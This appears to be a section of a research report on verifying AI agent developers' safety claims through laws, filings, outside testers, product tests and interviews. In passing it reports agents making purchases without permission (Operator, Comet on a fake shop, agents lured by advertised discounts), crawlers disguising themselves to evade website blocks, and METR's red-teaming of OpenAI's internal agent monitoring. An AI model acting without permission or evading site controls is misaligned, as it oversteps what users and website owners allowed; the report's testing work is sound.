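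| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | 10²⁵ operations for the main safety duties | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The state laws may still face a federal challenge. President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force against state AI laws that are more than "minimally burdensome". By June 2026 the White House did not appear to have taken any state to court, according to AP's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*.

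### Most agent developers fall outside these laws

The state laws apply to companies that train very large models, and most agent developers don't train such models. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found that only Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the Chinese developers ran their own proprietary models, while most of the others relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI make ten of the 30 agents and very probably fall under California's law. The other 19 developers, with 20 agents, probably don't. This count is uncertain because few companies disclose how much computing power they use for training. Microsoft, Alibaba and ByteDance could afford to train a model above the law's threshold. If all three have done so, 16 of the 22 developers and 17 of the 30 agents still fall outside the law.

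The laws also deal with models and contain little about the products that companies build on them. HubSpot's Breeze agents, for example, run only on OpenAI's models. OpenAI has to describe the catastrophic risks of a model above the threshold, but California's law doesn't require HubSpot to explain how a customer can stop an agent mid-task. The index found no documented way to do so. Legal disclosures could help researchers fill in the fields on risk assessment and outside testing for a few agents, but rarely those on sandboxing or stop controls.

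Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also publish more about safety than most agent developers, so the laws will be more useful for checking the most complete entries than for filling in the emptiest ones.

### What a compute threshold misses

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, including some that had advanced the frontier. Lawmakers chose that threshold to identify the most capable models, but it therefore misses some of them.

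California's law treats a company that has trained even one model above the threshold as a frontier developer, so Anthropic probably still has to publish a framework. But the law requires risk summaries only for models above the threshold. For a new Claude model below it, researchers would depend on what Anthropic chose to publish, as they did before the law. The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk also applies to a developer's frontier models, so it may not cover a false claim about a smaller model.

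If a company releases a model without a risk summary, outsiders can't tell whether the company broke the law or the model fell below the threshold. An empty cell in an inventory is ambiguous in the same way. Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute have typically been too high, so a researcher who relied on them could accuse the company of breaking a rule that didn't apply.

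Whether a model passes the threshold also depends on which training is counted. California includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a developer trains an existing model further. A model that took 8 × 10²⁵ operations in its first training run and 3 × 10²⁵ afterwards would be above the threshold, at 1.1 × 10²⁶, but a company that counted only the first run would put it below.

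The EU's threshold covers more of these models. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would fall under the EU's safety duties but not California's, although most of the resulting evidence would go to the AI Office and stay there. California's definitions may also change, because from January 2027 the state's technology department must review them every year and recommend updates, according to the California Legislature.

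### Securities filings

About half of the 22 agent developers are publicly traded, including some, such as Salesforce and SAP, that the AI disclosure laws probably don't cover. Anthropic became publicly traded on 19 November 2026.

A false statement in a securities filing can be expensive. If the document a company publishes before first selling shares contains an important falsehood, US investors can sue even if the mistake was innocent. The Securities and Exchange Commission can also bring a case. In March 2024 it fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for false claims about how they used AI. Investors can claim far more than those fines or the $1 million maximum penalty under California's AI law. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to Fortune's report on its filing, or about $1 million every eight minutes.

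Filings are also useful because they may mention weaknesses that a company would play down in a questionnaire to look better. Disclosing a weakness in a filing is safer for the company, because investors who received a clear warning will find it harder to sue. But lawyers tend to include every risk they can think of, so a warning that safeguards may fail is weak evidence that they have failed.

Researchers will learn most from filings about matters that involve money, such as lawsuits, spending and investments. For example, a filing could confirm Meta's 49% stake in Scale AI, one of the outside testers Meta named. Safety measures such as a stop button or a sandbox will rarely matter enough to investors to appear in a filing.

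### Certificates, G7 reports and archived pages

Security certificates cover more agents than any other outside record. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found documented compliance with at least one standard for 25 of the 30 agents, including only one of the five from Chinese companies. It found references to an AI safety framework for 15 of the 30.

The certificates cover different things from the index's safety fields. For SOC 2, a common American standard, an accounting firm examines a company's controls for protecting customers' data. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how a company manages its AI work. A company can hold both certificates and still offer an agent that obeys a malicious instruction on a web page. The company also helps decide which products and controls the auditor examines. HubSpot reports that a security firm tried to break into Breeze, but doesn't describe the method or results.

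Some certificates are easy to check. The US government publishes a list of the cloud services it has approved under its FedRAMP programme, so a false claim would be easy to expose. SOC 2 reports are harder to check because companies usually show them only to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement.

Reports under the G7's Hiroshima process are weaker evidence. Companies answer a common set of questions about how they manage AI risks, and the OECD publishes the answers. Nobody audits them, and the process has no penalty for a false answer. A researcher can compare the answers with a company's other statements, but they may match only because the same department wrote both.

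Archived web pages can prove what any developer with a public website wrote and when, though they can't show whether the company does what it wrote. The AI Agent Index team archived every web source it linked to, so a developer can't remove a claim and then deny having made it. Archived copies could also show whether OpenAI changed its web page on safety plans between the 2025 and 2026 surveys, or only its description of the plan.

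### Incident reports and other companies' records

California requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists what a report must contain, including the date, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The narrow definition of an incident includes, for example, a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, but it would exclude most of the security flaws that researchers have found in AI agents.

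From 2027 the state will publish only anonymised totals of incidents, which will rarely help researchers check a single company's answers. If the total is zero, researchers will know that no covered developer reported an incident that the state had reviewed. If the total is three, any developer could still claim that none of those incidents was its own.

Other companies sometimes have better evidence. Perplexity publishes the names its software uses to identify itself to websites. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, documented Perplexity crawlers that didn't use these names and got around blocks. Anthropic says its crawlers respect the instructions websites give them, but some site operators have described periods when the crawlers appeared to ignore those instructions. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* included both kinds of evidence.

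Website operators see what an AI agent does on their sites whether or not its developer answers emails. But they may be in a dispute with the developer, so their accounts need checking too. Their records also cover only what the agent does on the web, which is a small part of what an inventory documents.

### Checking the outside testers that companies named

Companies' claims about outside testing are among the easiest to check, because each involves a second organisation. In the July 2026 AI Safety Index survey, four companies named organisations that had tested their latest models or done related work.

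| Company | Testers named | Who can publish the findings, according to the company |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | US CAISI, UK AISI, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, Gray Swan, FAR.AI | Depends on the tester; findings from before release need OpenAI's approval |
| Anthropic | UK AISI | The tester, after Anthropic's review; Anthropic also writes a summary |
| Google DeepMind | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Google publishes its own summary |
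| Meta | Scale AI, HandshakeAI, Apollo Research, Irregular, Deloitte, Faculty AI, SecureBio, Frontier Design | No answer |

CAISI and AISI are the American and British government institutes that test AI models. The table contains 19 claims about 14 testers, counting each company-tester pair once. Three companies named Apollo Research.

The answers about outside testing link only to the companies' own documents, not to anything the testers wrote, so all 19 claims rest on the companies' word. OpenAI comes closest to citing the testers. It says that METR, UK AISI and SecureBio have published work independently, and it quotes METR as saying that OpenAI's review led to no changes in "conclusions, takeaways or tone". But METR chose not to evaluate GPT-5.5, the model in question, so the quotation must be about earlier work.

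The next step is to search the 14 testers' websites and write to those that have published nothing on the model. A tester's report should count as confirmation only if it names the same model and shows that testing took place before release. Ideally it would also describe the tester's access. OpenAI says that at least one tester used a version of the model without its usual safety training and that the longest period of access was more than two weeks, both of which a tester could confirm.

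Some claims are too vague to confirm. Meta describes its work with Deloitte, Faculty AI, SecureBio and Frontier Design as "engagements for biodefense and biosecurity", which include modelling threats and designing experiments. If one of these firms confirmed that it had worked for Meta, researchers still wouldn't know whether it had tested the model. That leaves 15 claims that clearly describe tests.

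A tester's silence wouldn't show that a developer's claim is false. OpenAI says that confidentiality agreements cover findings from before release, and that some government testers prefer to keep their full findings private. Outsiders may therefore be unable to tell a confidential test from one that never took place. Developers could solve much of this problem by letting every tester confirm that it tested the model, which version it tested and when. These facts wouldn't help an attacker or a competitor much.

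Testers' reports can also correct a developer's account. In October 2026, METR published *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, which found OpenAI's internal monitoring less complete than a reader of OpenAI's public description might assume. Neither desk research nor a questionnaire could have established that, because the evidence was inside the company and METR needed OpenAI's permission to see it. A company with more to hide can refuse access.

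### Does it matter who pays the tester?

A tester's confirmation is worth less if the tester depends on the developer for money. The best evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different system in a two-year experiment with 473 plants (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

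The researchers left 240 plants under the old rules and randomly assigned the other 233 to a new system. Instead of letting those 233 plants choose their auditors, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers repeated some of the measurements to check whether the auditors had reported them correctly. In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

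Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, a common air pollutant, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Plants in the new system also reduced their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations.

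Some auditors worked under both systems and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the difference came from their incentives and not only from who they were. But the experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the central fund alone. The repeat measurements may have mattered just as much.

Pollution audits are also easier to repeat than AI tests. An engineer can return to a chimney with the same instrument, but an AI company may have changed its model since the first test, and few organisations have the skills to repeat a test for dangerous abilities. AI testers with a public reputation may have more to lose from a false report than the auditors in Gujarat did. The experiment shows that hiring an outsider isn't enough to get an honest report, but it doesn't show that paid AI testers misreport their findings.

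That is a concern for the Illinois law, because developers will hire their own auditors. The state could reduce the risk by assigning auditors from an approved list and having someone else repeat part of their work.

In its 2026 AI Safety Index survey, the Future of Life Institute for the first time asked companies to describe each outside tester's financial and governance ties to them and commercial dependence on them. This lets companies list all their outside testing while experts judge the testers' independence separately. But the preceding question still asks only for testers without financial or governance ties, so a company that follows the instructions strictly would leave out the testers for which the new question matters most.

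Companies also define financial ties differently in their answers. OpenAI gives testers free use of its models for their evaluations and doesn't regard this as a financial incentive. Google DeepMind pays its testers and says payment doesn't depend on their conclusions. The Gujarat auditors' fees didn't formally depend on a favourable result either, but a plant could hire a different auditor the following year. It would be more useful to ask who chooses the tester, who pays it and who decides whether to hire it again.

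### Language models as search aids

Language models can help researchers find outside records, but in the two indexes that used them, the models mostly searched the developers' own pages. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, researchers used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to screen the entries. The model searched the web for evidence on each field, then wrote its own version of the entry with sources, a confidence rating and any disagreement with the original. A human annotator compared the two versions and checked every source.

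The researchers told GPT-5.2 to look for official documentation, press releases, developers' blogs and similar pages. These sources could show that an annotator had misread a developer's claim, but were unlikely to show that the claim itself was false. The instructions also included the existing entry, which may have made the model more likely to confirm it.

The search agent for the Foundation Model Transparency Index had a similar limit. Wan and colleagues built it on Anthropic's Claude 4 and restricted it to websites they specified for each company. This restriction suits an index of what companies disclose, but it excludes the sources that could contradict those companies.

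The agent was better at finding information about how people use a model after its release than about training data and computing power. On use, it found information that the human team had missed for an average of 8.7 indicators per company, and missed information that the team had found for 2.7. On training data and computing power, it found extra information for only 0.5 indicators and missed some for 2.8. Wan and colleagues think this is because information on training is usually deep inside a few long documents, while information on use is spread across many pages. Claude 4 came out in 2025 and newer models are much more capable, so the weakness with long documents may have shrunk.

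Using a developer's model to check that developer is a conflict of interest. Claude searched for information on Anthropic, and GPT-5.2 screened the entries for five OpenAI agents. The Transparency Index shows no clear favouritism. Claude found additional information on 13 indicators for Anthropic, the same as its average across the six companies, and missed information on nine, compared with an average of eight. One company isn't enough to rule out bias, but adding a second model from another developer would be an easy safeguard.

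Two separate searches also make it possible to estimate how much public information both have missed. Suppose the human team finds evidence on 40 indicators and the agent on 45, with 32 in both lists. The agent has found 32 of the team's 40, or 80%. If it finds the same share of everything that is public, its 45 indicators are 80% of the total, which is therefore about 56:

total ≈ (40 × 45)/32 ≈ 56

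Together the two searches found 53 pages, and the overlap between them suggests that there are about three more that neither found. Ecologists use this method to estimate the size of an animal population from how many animals they catch twice. It assumes that the two searches are independent, but some pages are easy for everyone to find, so the number missed is probably higher than three.

A language model would be more useful if it took each claim in an inventory and searched for evidence outside the developer's website, such as a tester's report, a court document or an archived page. A person would still have to read what it found, but the model would save a lot of time on 1,350 entries.

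### Why agreement between annotators isn't accuracy

As evidence of accuracy, inventories often report how rarely their researchers disagreed. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, reviewers and annotators disagreed on 37 of 1,350 fields, or 2.7%. This low rate shows that the researchers applied their definitions consistently, but not that the entries are true.

If a developer claims to run its agent in a sandbox but doesn't, two careful researchers who read the same page will agree that it uses one, and both will be wrong. Comparing their answers also won't reveal a sandbox that the developer has never described.

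A calculation shows how much annotators' agreement can differ from their accuracy. Suppose two annotators independently read documents that each say whether or not a developer follows a practice. Each annotator misreads a share *e* of the documents, and a share *d* of the documents give the wrong answer.

agreement = (1 − *e*)² + *e*²

accuracy of one annotator = (1 − *d*)(1 − *e*) + *d* × *e*

If two annotators each misread 2% of the documents and 20% of the documents are wrong, the annotators will agree 96% of the time, but each will be right about the practice only 79% of the time. If half of the documents were wrong, they would still agree 96% of the time, because agreement depends only on how often they misread the documents.

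The AI Agent Index also had few disagreements partly because reviewers looked at entries a colleague had already written, and it is easier to accept an existing answer than to arrive at the same one separately. For the Transparency Index, two people scored each of 1,300 items independently and agreed on 89.4%. About 31% of the initial scores were points and the rest were zeros, so even two people awarding points at random at that rate would have agreed 57% of the time.

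Wan and colleagues' two scorers agreed more often in 2025 than in either earlier edition, but the average score still rose by almost ten points out of 100 after companies saw their results. The scorers had agreed on many scores while both missing the same information. The companies may have corrected only the scores that were too low, so the final scores may also be wrong.

Agreement rates are still worth publishing, because an index is unreliable if its researchers can't agree on what a page says. But readers would learn more about accuracy if each inventory also published the share of its entries that someone had checked against an outside record, and how many of those were wrong.

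## What can be learned by testing developers instead of asking them?

Outside records cover few agent developers, but researchers can also produce their own evidence by writing to a developer as a customer would, or by using its product and recording what happens. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* relied on documents instead.

### How an audit study works

In an audit study, researchers send comparable requests to organisations, changing one feature at random and keeping everything else the same, and record what the organisations do. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented CVs. Employers called back about 10% of CVs with typically white names and about 6.5% of those with typically Black names. Because the names were assigned at random, other differences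 between the CVs are unlikely to explain the gap.

The method didn't need any employer to admit to discriminating, and an employer that never called back still produced a result. When an organisation ignores a questionnaire, researchers can't tell how it would have answered. The outcome in an audit study is whatever the organisation does after it gets the request, even if it does nothing, so no organisation drops out of the results.

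### Asking for an anonymous company by email

A study of firms that set up companies for clients is a close precedent for testing AI developers by email. A shell company is a legal entity with no real business, and criminals use anonymous ones to hide money. International standards require firms that sell shell companies to identify the real owner. Few firms would admit in a survey to ignoring this rule, so Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2013), in *Using Field Experiments in International Relations*, tested whether firms followed it by asking them for anonymous companies.

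Their book *Global Shell Games* (2014) describes the whole project. They posed as customers who wanted confidentiality and sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 firms in 182 countries. Some emails contained only the request. Others also mentioned the international rules, offered extra money for secrecy, or came from a sender whose background suggested corruption or terrorist financing.

The researchers recorded whether each firm asked for certified identity documents, asked for weaker proof, asked for none, refused or didn't reply. Of the replies, 48% didn't ask for proper identification, including 22% that asked for none. Mentioning the rules didn't make firms more careful, and offering extra money made them much less careful.

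Firms in rich countries did worse than those in tax havens, although rich countries had largely written the standards. In *Anonymous shell companies*, Allred, Findley and colleagues studied 1,639 firms in 176 countries and also found that those in OECD countries were significantly less compliant. Anyone who judged these firms by their governments' public commitments would have trusted the less compliant ones.

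The firms that didn't reply were harder to interpret. A firm may not reply because the address is dead, because nobody has time, or because the customer looks like a criminal, and nobody can tell which reason applies to a single firm. But random assignment spreads dead addresses and busy firms about evenly across the versions of the email, so if one version gets clearly fewer replies, something in that version caused it. The cause could still be a spam filter reacting to a word in the text.

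Firms replied less often to customers who looked corrupt, but those that did reply were also less likely to demand certified documents. Whether that counts as more caution or less depends on how researchers treat silence. Suppose 100 firms get a plain email and 100 get a suspicious one:

| | Plain email | Suspicious email |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that reply | 60 | 40 |
| Replies that don't ask for proper identification | 24 | 20 |
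| Share of replies | 40% | 50% |
| Share of all firms contacted | 24% | 20% |

These invented firms look less careful with the suspicious customer if researchers count only replies, and more careful if they count every firm contacted. Counting every firm is safer because the email itself affects who replies. A test of AI developers should likewise report results for all the developers contacted before reporting results for those that answered.

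### Writing as a customer and as a researcher

Inventories don't show whether a silent developer has nothing to report or just doesn't answer researchers. To find out, a team could send each developer the same safety question twice, once from a prospective customer and once from a researcher. A good question would be whether a user can stop the agent mid-task, and how, because customers have good reason to ask it and the team can check the answer by using the product.

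Researchers should toss a coin to decide which sender writes first. If the customer always wrote first and developers tended to ignore a repeated question, the results would wrongly suggest that developers prefer customers. Both messages should go to the same address, since otherwise the test might only compare how the sales department and the press office handle messages.

| Who gets an answer | What it suggests |
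|---|---|
| Both | The developer can answer, so a blank in an inventory may come from how or where the researchers asked |
| Only the customer | The developer has the information but doesn't give it to researchers |
| Only the researcher | The customer may have looked too small to bother with, or sales staff didn't know |
| Neither | The developer is hard to reach, which says little about its practices |

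Sales staff want to sell the product and may not know how it works, so their replies are a problem. A chatbot may answer within seconds and make something up. The team should record who or what answered, count automatic acknowledgements separately, and ask for a link or document that supports the answer. A well-supported reply is still a disclosure, but desk research might never have found it.

The developer may also recognise the test, especially if two strangers ask the same question in the same words within a week. The team can make this less likely by wording the question in two ways, assigning the versions to the senders at random, and leaving about a month between messages. If a developer says it has noticed the test, the team should keep that developer in the main results and separately report the results without it.

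### How much 30 developers can show

Suppose the team contacts 30 developers. Twelve answer both senders, eight answer neither and ten answer only one. The 20 developers that treated the senders alike don't reveal a preference, so the comparison depends on the other ten. If the sender made no difference, each of those ten would be as likely to have answered the researcher as the customer. The probability that at least nine of them would favour the same sender is then

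2 × (10 + 1)/2¹⁰ = 22/1,024 ≈ 0.02

There are ten ways for exactly nine of the ten to favour the customer and one way for all ten to do so. The formula doubles the sum because the developers could equally have favoured the researcher. For eight out of ten, the probability is 0.11, so at the usual threshold of 0.05, at least nine must favour the same sender for the difference to be statistically significant. If nine favour the customer, 21 of the 30 developers (70%) answered the customer and 13 (43%) answered the researcher.

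Sending both messages to every developer is much better than splitting the developers into two groups. If 15 developers got only the customer's message and 11 answered, while another 15 got only the researcher's and six answered, the gap would be slightly larger, at 73% to 40%. But a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 14% of the time, because the two groups might contain different kinds of developers.

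The paired test can still easily miss a real preference. The last column of this table assumes that a developer that answers only one sender has an 80% chance of answering the customer.

| Developers that answer only one sender | Needed on the same side | Probability by chance | Chance of detecting the preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Not possible | – | 0% |
| 6 | 6 | 0.03 | 26% |
| 10 | 9 | 0.02 | 38% |
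| 15 | 12 | 0.04 | 65% |
| 20 | 15 | 0.04 | 80% |

With ten such developers, the test would miss even this strong preference more than half the time, so a result that isn't statistically significant would not be evidence that developers treat researchers and customers alike. The AI Agent Index covers only 22 developers, so a team would have to add some from other inventories to reach 30.

Individual replies can be useful without any statistics. If a developer with "None found" under stop controls sends the customer a help page about its stop button, the team can correct that entry regardless of how the other 29 developers respond.

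### Deception and staff time

Researchers often defend deception in audit studies by pointing out that organisations behave differently when they know someone is studying them. But the people who read the emails haven't agreed to take part. At 15 minutes per message, 60 messages would take about 15 hours of staff time across all 30 developers, which seems modest, though a salesperson who thinks a large contract is at stake could spend far longer on a single message.

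The team can avoid much of the deception. Universities and small companies buy AI agents, so a real buyer could ask the question under their own name. The buyer wouldn't mention the study but wouldn't have to lie. If the team does invent a customer, it should be a small one, and the team should decline calls and demonstrations.

Tests can harm the people who receive them, as a 2021 study of websites showed. Researchers at Princeton and Radboud universities emailed the sites under invented names to ask how they handled requests under privacy laws. The emails cited a legal deadline, and some recipients saw them as a threat and consulted lawyers. Jonathan Mayer, who led the project at Princeton, apologised, and the team stopped the study and promised to delete the replies. Princeton's ethics board had decided beforehand that the study didn't count as research on human subjects, so a board's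 clearance doesn't guarantee that a test is harmless.

Findley and colleagues also had clearance from a university ethics board. A team testing AI developers should seek the same clearance, leave legal threats and deadlines out of its messages, send no more messages than it needs, and delete employees' names. It should write down its coding rules before sending the first message, keep that plan private until the test is over, and then tell the developers what it did. It should publish only totals, without naming companies, because one that seems unresponsive may have missed an email that went to spam.

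### Reporting a harmless problem

Many developers publish a contact for people who find a security flaw or dangerous behaviour. A team can send a report to test whether anyone answers, and record when any reply comes and what it contains. Most agents in the AI Agent Index have a documented programme for such reports, but the index doesn't show whether anyone answers them.

*How are voluntary commitments on vulnerability reporting*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes test reports sent to AI companies that had promised governments they would have channels for reporting vulnerabilities. As of February 2024, Google scored 20 out of 20, Anthropic 13, Amazon 6 and IBM 5. A company could have scored 17, enough for the top five, by listing a contact email and responding to queries. Companies handled ordinary security flaws better than problems with a model's behaviour. The scores are nearly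 three years old, so the test is more useful as a model for a new one than as a guide to the companies today.

More recently, in *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents*, Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues (2025) tested eight agents from seven developers and sent the developers 13 reports about real flaws in the agents.

| Latest outcome | Reports | Agent or model |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1 | Perplexity's Comet |
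| Under investigation | 2 | Google's Project Mariner, Amazon's Nova Act |
| Developer asked for more information | 3 | Anthropic's Claude |
| Dismissed | 5 | Browserbase's Director (4), ChatGPT Agent (1) |
| No response | 2 | Browser Use |

Six of the seven developers responded, compared with 23% of those asked for corrections to the AI Agent Index. The comparison is rough because most of the seven are large companies and the reports described actual flaws. Still, it suggests that developers that ignore a request for corrections to an index may answer a report sent to their security team, whose job is to read such messages.

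A quick reply isn't always helpful. Director's developer dismissed all four reports within about a day, including one about an outdated browser. The agent ran on a version of Chromium, the software behind Chrome, that was 16 major versions out of date and had 340 publicly listed vulnerabilities. But the developer updated the browser within three weeks of dismissing the report. A test that recorded only replies would have missed the update, so the team should also check later whether the problem remains.

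The problem reported to the developer has to be real, but it can be as minor as a broken link in the safety documentation or a small fault found while using the product. An invented flaw would take staff away from real ones, and the developer would be right to dismiss it. The team should record when it receives the first automatic reply, the first reply from a person and the first reply that deals with the problem, because a median based on automatic replies would make every company look fast.

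Some developers have no contact to write to. Piao, Li and Woods of the University of Edinburgh studied 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% had no established policy for receiving vulnerability reports. Only 18% mentioned AI risks. A team should list "no contact found" as a separate outcome and keep those developers in the total, because otherwise the results would describe only the better-prepared part of the industry.

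### Does an agent identify itself and follow a website's rules?

Researchers can check some documented controls by using a developer's product on their own accounts and websites. A researcher who runs a website can see every page an agent requests there, regardless of what the developer has published.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* found that seven of the 30 agents publish stable names and network addresses that let websites recognise them. It found no clear statement on web conduct for 16 of the agents. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026) tested related software, which AI companies use to fetch web pages when a user asks a question. The researchers put a different tag in each link they gave to the AI services, so they knew which company's software had followed it even if the software used a false name.

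They also looked at robots.txt, a file in which a website lists the pages that automated visitors should leave alone.

| Company | Stated policy on robots.txt | Name its software gave | Did it read the file? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The rules may not apply when a user starts the visit | ChatGPT-User | No |
| Anthropic | Its bots respect the file | Claude-User | Yes, in the hour before 99.9% of page requests |
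| xAI | No statement either way | An ordinary Mac browser | No request that could be traced to xAI |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's software behaved as the companies had said it would. For xAI, the test revealed behaviour that desk research would have missed. xAI's software sent a median of six requests per question from more than a thousand networks, and most of the requests that Chen and colleagues checked by hand didn't come from data centres. A website would struggle to recognise these requests as coming from an AI company.

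The robots.txt result doesn't show conclusively which software follows the file. Software that never reads it can't be following it, but software that reads it might still ignore a ban. Chen and colleagues couldn't test for this because their file banned no one. A better test would ban one page, ask the agent for information that appears only there, and see whether it visits the page. The tags also didn't work for requests for robots.txt itself, so xAI's software could have read the file under its browser name.

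*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) tested seven AI agents that click and type on websites. Each agent ran 1,000 trials on a site built for the study, where it booked flights, shopped and posted in a forum. The researchers then switched on Cloudflare's free tools for blocking AI bots and repeated the tasks. Only Manus could not complete them, probably because it is registered with Cloudflare under its own name. Agents that identify themselves more openly are easier to block, which gives developers a reason not to make their agents identifiable.

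*The 2025 AI Agent Index* reports that ChatGPT Agent signs its requests so that websites can recognise it, but the agent still completed its tasks. The requests may have been signed even so, because a blocking tool may not act on a signature it receives. A researcher would have to check the website's own records to see whether the signature was there.

### Does it ask before paying and stop when told?

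According to AARP, OpenAI has promised that ChatGPT will ask permission before "taking actions with real-world consequences, like making a purchase". OpenAI's earlier agent, Operator, had spent $31 on a dozen eggs while a newspaper columnist was testing it. When Consumer Reports asked OpenAI's browser Atlas to book a restaurant table, it completed every step up to the final confirmation. That is consistent with the promise, but a single booking can't show how reliably OpenAI keeps it.

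Repeated tests show that an agent's behaviour can vary. For *Scamlexity*, the security company Guardio built a fake Walmart shop and told Comet to buy an Apple Watch. In one run, Comet filled in the saved address and card details and bought the watch without asking. In others, it refused or left the checkout to the user. Guardio doesn't say how many runs ended each way, so readers can't tell how often Comet fails to ask. Guardio also sells protection against online fraud, so it may benefit from publicising such failures.

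An agent's behavior also depends on the page it sees. *Machine-Readable Ads* (2025) tested the agent Browser Use with three language models. The agents didn't buy a subscription to read a paywalled article, even though it would have helped with the task. But when a site advertised a 20% discount and a chance to win a holiday, they subscribed in most runs. A test with only the paywalled article would have made the agents look much more careful.

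One purchase without permission is enough to disprove a claim that an agent always asks. Showing that it reliably asks takes many runs. If an agent asks in all *n* independent runs, the highest failure rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a researcher sees no failures in 20 runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. With 60 runs, that upper limit falls to about 5%. These limits apply only to the pages and product version that the researcher tested. Using a fake shop on the researcher's own website and a payment card with a low limit keeps the harm from a failure small.

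A researcher could test a stop control by having the agent fill in 50 forms on a test website and pressing stop after the tenth. The website's records would show how many more forms arrived and when the last one did. These records are better evidence than an on-screen message that the agent has stopped, because a copy of the agent might still be running on the developer's servers. The researcher should repeat the test by pressing stop while the agent is partway through a form, and again with tasks that start on a schedule.

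### Limits of testing the product

Product tests can be cheap. Chen and colleagues spent about $400 on access to the models, and a small team could repeat many of these tests every few months. Repeating them would be worthwhile because products' behaviour changes. Earlier in October 2026, Anthropic's software ignored the "no-store" instruction on pages of the researchers' site, which tells software not to keep a copy. In the middle of that month, while the researchers were still testing, it began to fetch a fresh copy of those pages. An inventory should give the date and product version with every test result.

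A count of problems also depends on what the researchers include. Ukani and colleagues report 30 privacy concerns across eight agents, but seven of these are cases of an agent sending data to a model on someone else's servers. The researchers learned this from documentation, not from a test, and most AI products work this way. Their finding that six of the eight agents gave no warning about a known phishing page is much more informative.

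A company's terms of service may restrict automated use or testing. Researchers who use their own accounts and websites stay out of other people's systems but are still bound by those terms, so they should read them and get legal advice before they start. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria paid for the computing their agents used and kept to the providers' usage limits. Asking for permission is safer but warns the developer that a test is coming. Researchers could instead ask for general permission without saying when they will test.

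Developers could also make their products behave better on websites they know researchers use. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may treat a new, unknown website differently from a famous one even if its developer didn't intend it to. Changing the web address and design between rounds would make it harder for developers to recognize the test sites, but wouldn't stop agents from treating them differently from famous ones.

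If a test finds a flaw that attackers could use, the researchers should give the developer time to fix it before they publish. Ukani and colleagues write that they reported every vulnerability at least 90 days before publication. But their earliest reports date from 24 October 2025, and their paper was online by the end of December, less than 90 days later.

Enterprise agents are harder to test because some need a business contract and a company's own data to do anything useful. They also have the largest share of empty safety cells in the AI Agent Index, so testing will be hardest for the group with the least safety documentation.

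Some safety practices can't be inferred from how a product behaves. If an agent resists a malicious web page, its developer may have tested it for months or may have bought a model that was already resistant. If it fails, the developer may have run the right test and released the agent anyway. Researchers therefore can't use product tests to fill in the index's field on internal safety evaluations, or to learn who can delay a release, how a company treats whistleblowers, or which models employees use before the public does.

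## What can interviews with people inside the companies add?

Employees know much of what product tests can't reveal, and some may be willing to explain it in an interview. Political scientists use the term "elite interview" for a research interview with someone chosen for their position or inside knowledge, so a test engineer can count as "elite" just as much as a chief executive.

Interviews are most useful for learning how a practice works. Suppose a developer's safety framework requires a review board to approve each model. Someone who has dealt with the board can explain who sits on it, whether a product manager can overrule it, and what happened the last time it objected. An insider may also know why the company skipped a survey question, such as the one about contract clauses that deter whistleblowers.

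Interviews can't show how common a practice is. If 12 people at three of the 22 developers in the AI Agent Index all describe safety tests that finished late, the number of developers in the Index with late tests could be anywhere from three to 22.

### Getting past the press office

Kenneth Goldstein's *Getting in the Door* (2002), a guide to elite interviewing, treats access as a possible source of bias, because the people who refuse may differ from those who agree. At a large AI company, an interview request will often end up with the press office, which can decline it, offer a spokesperson or sit in on the call.

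Mendez (2020), in *Enlisting the gatekeeper*, found that the people who control access to policymakers and executives can start a chain of introductions. That could work at an AI company too, but a press officer who picks the interviewees also strongly influences what the researchers hear. A team should also write directly to people named in system cards and research papers, and ask each interviewee whom else to approach. It should record how it reached each person, because readers need to know if, for example, everyone the press office supplied says that tests finish on time and everyone else says they don't.

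Choosing interviewees at random would usually be a mistake. Tansey (2007), in *Process Tracing and Elite Interviewing*, argues for choosing them deliberately when the aim is to reconstruct how a decision came about. If 300 people worked on a model and six of them attended the meeting that approved its release, a random sample of 20 would miss all six about 66% of the time. A better approach is to start with people whose jobs probably put them in that meeting, then ask them who else influenced the decision. But people tend to recommend colleagues who agree with them, so if the first interviewees come from one unhappy team, the rest may too.

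### What the interviewee wants

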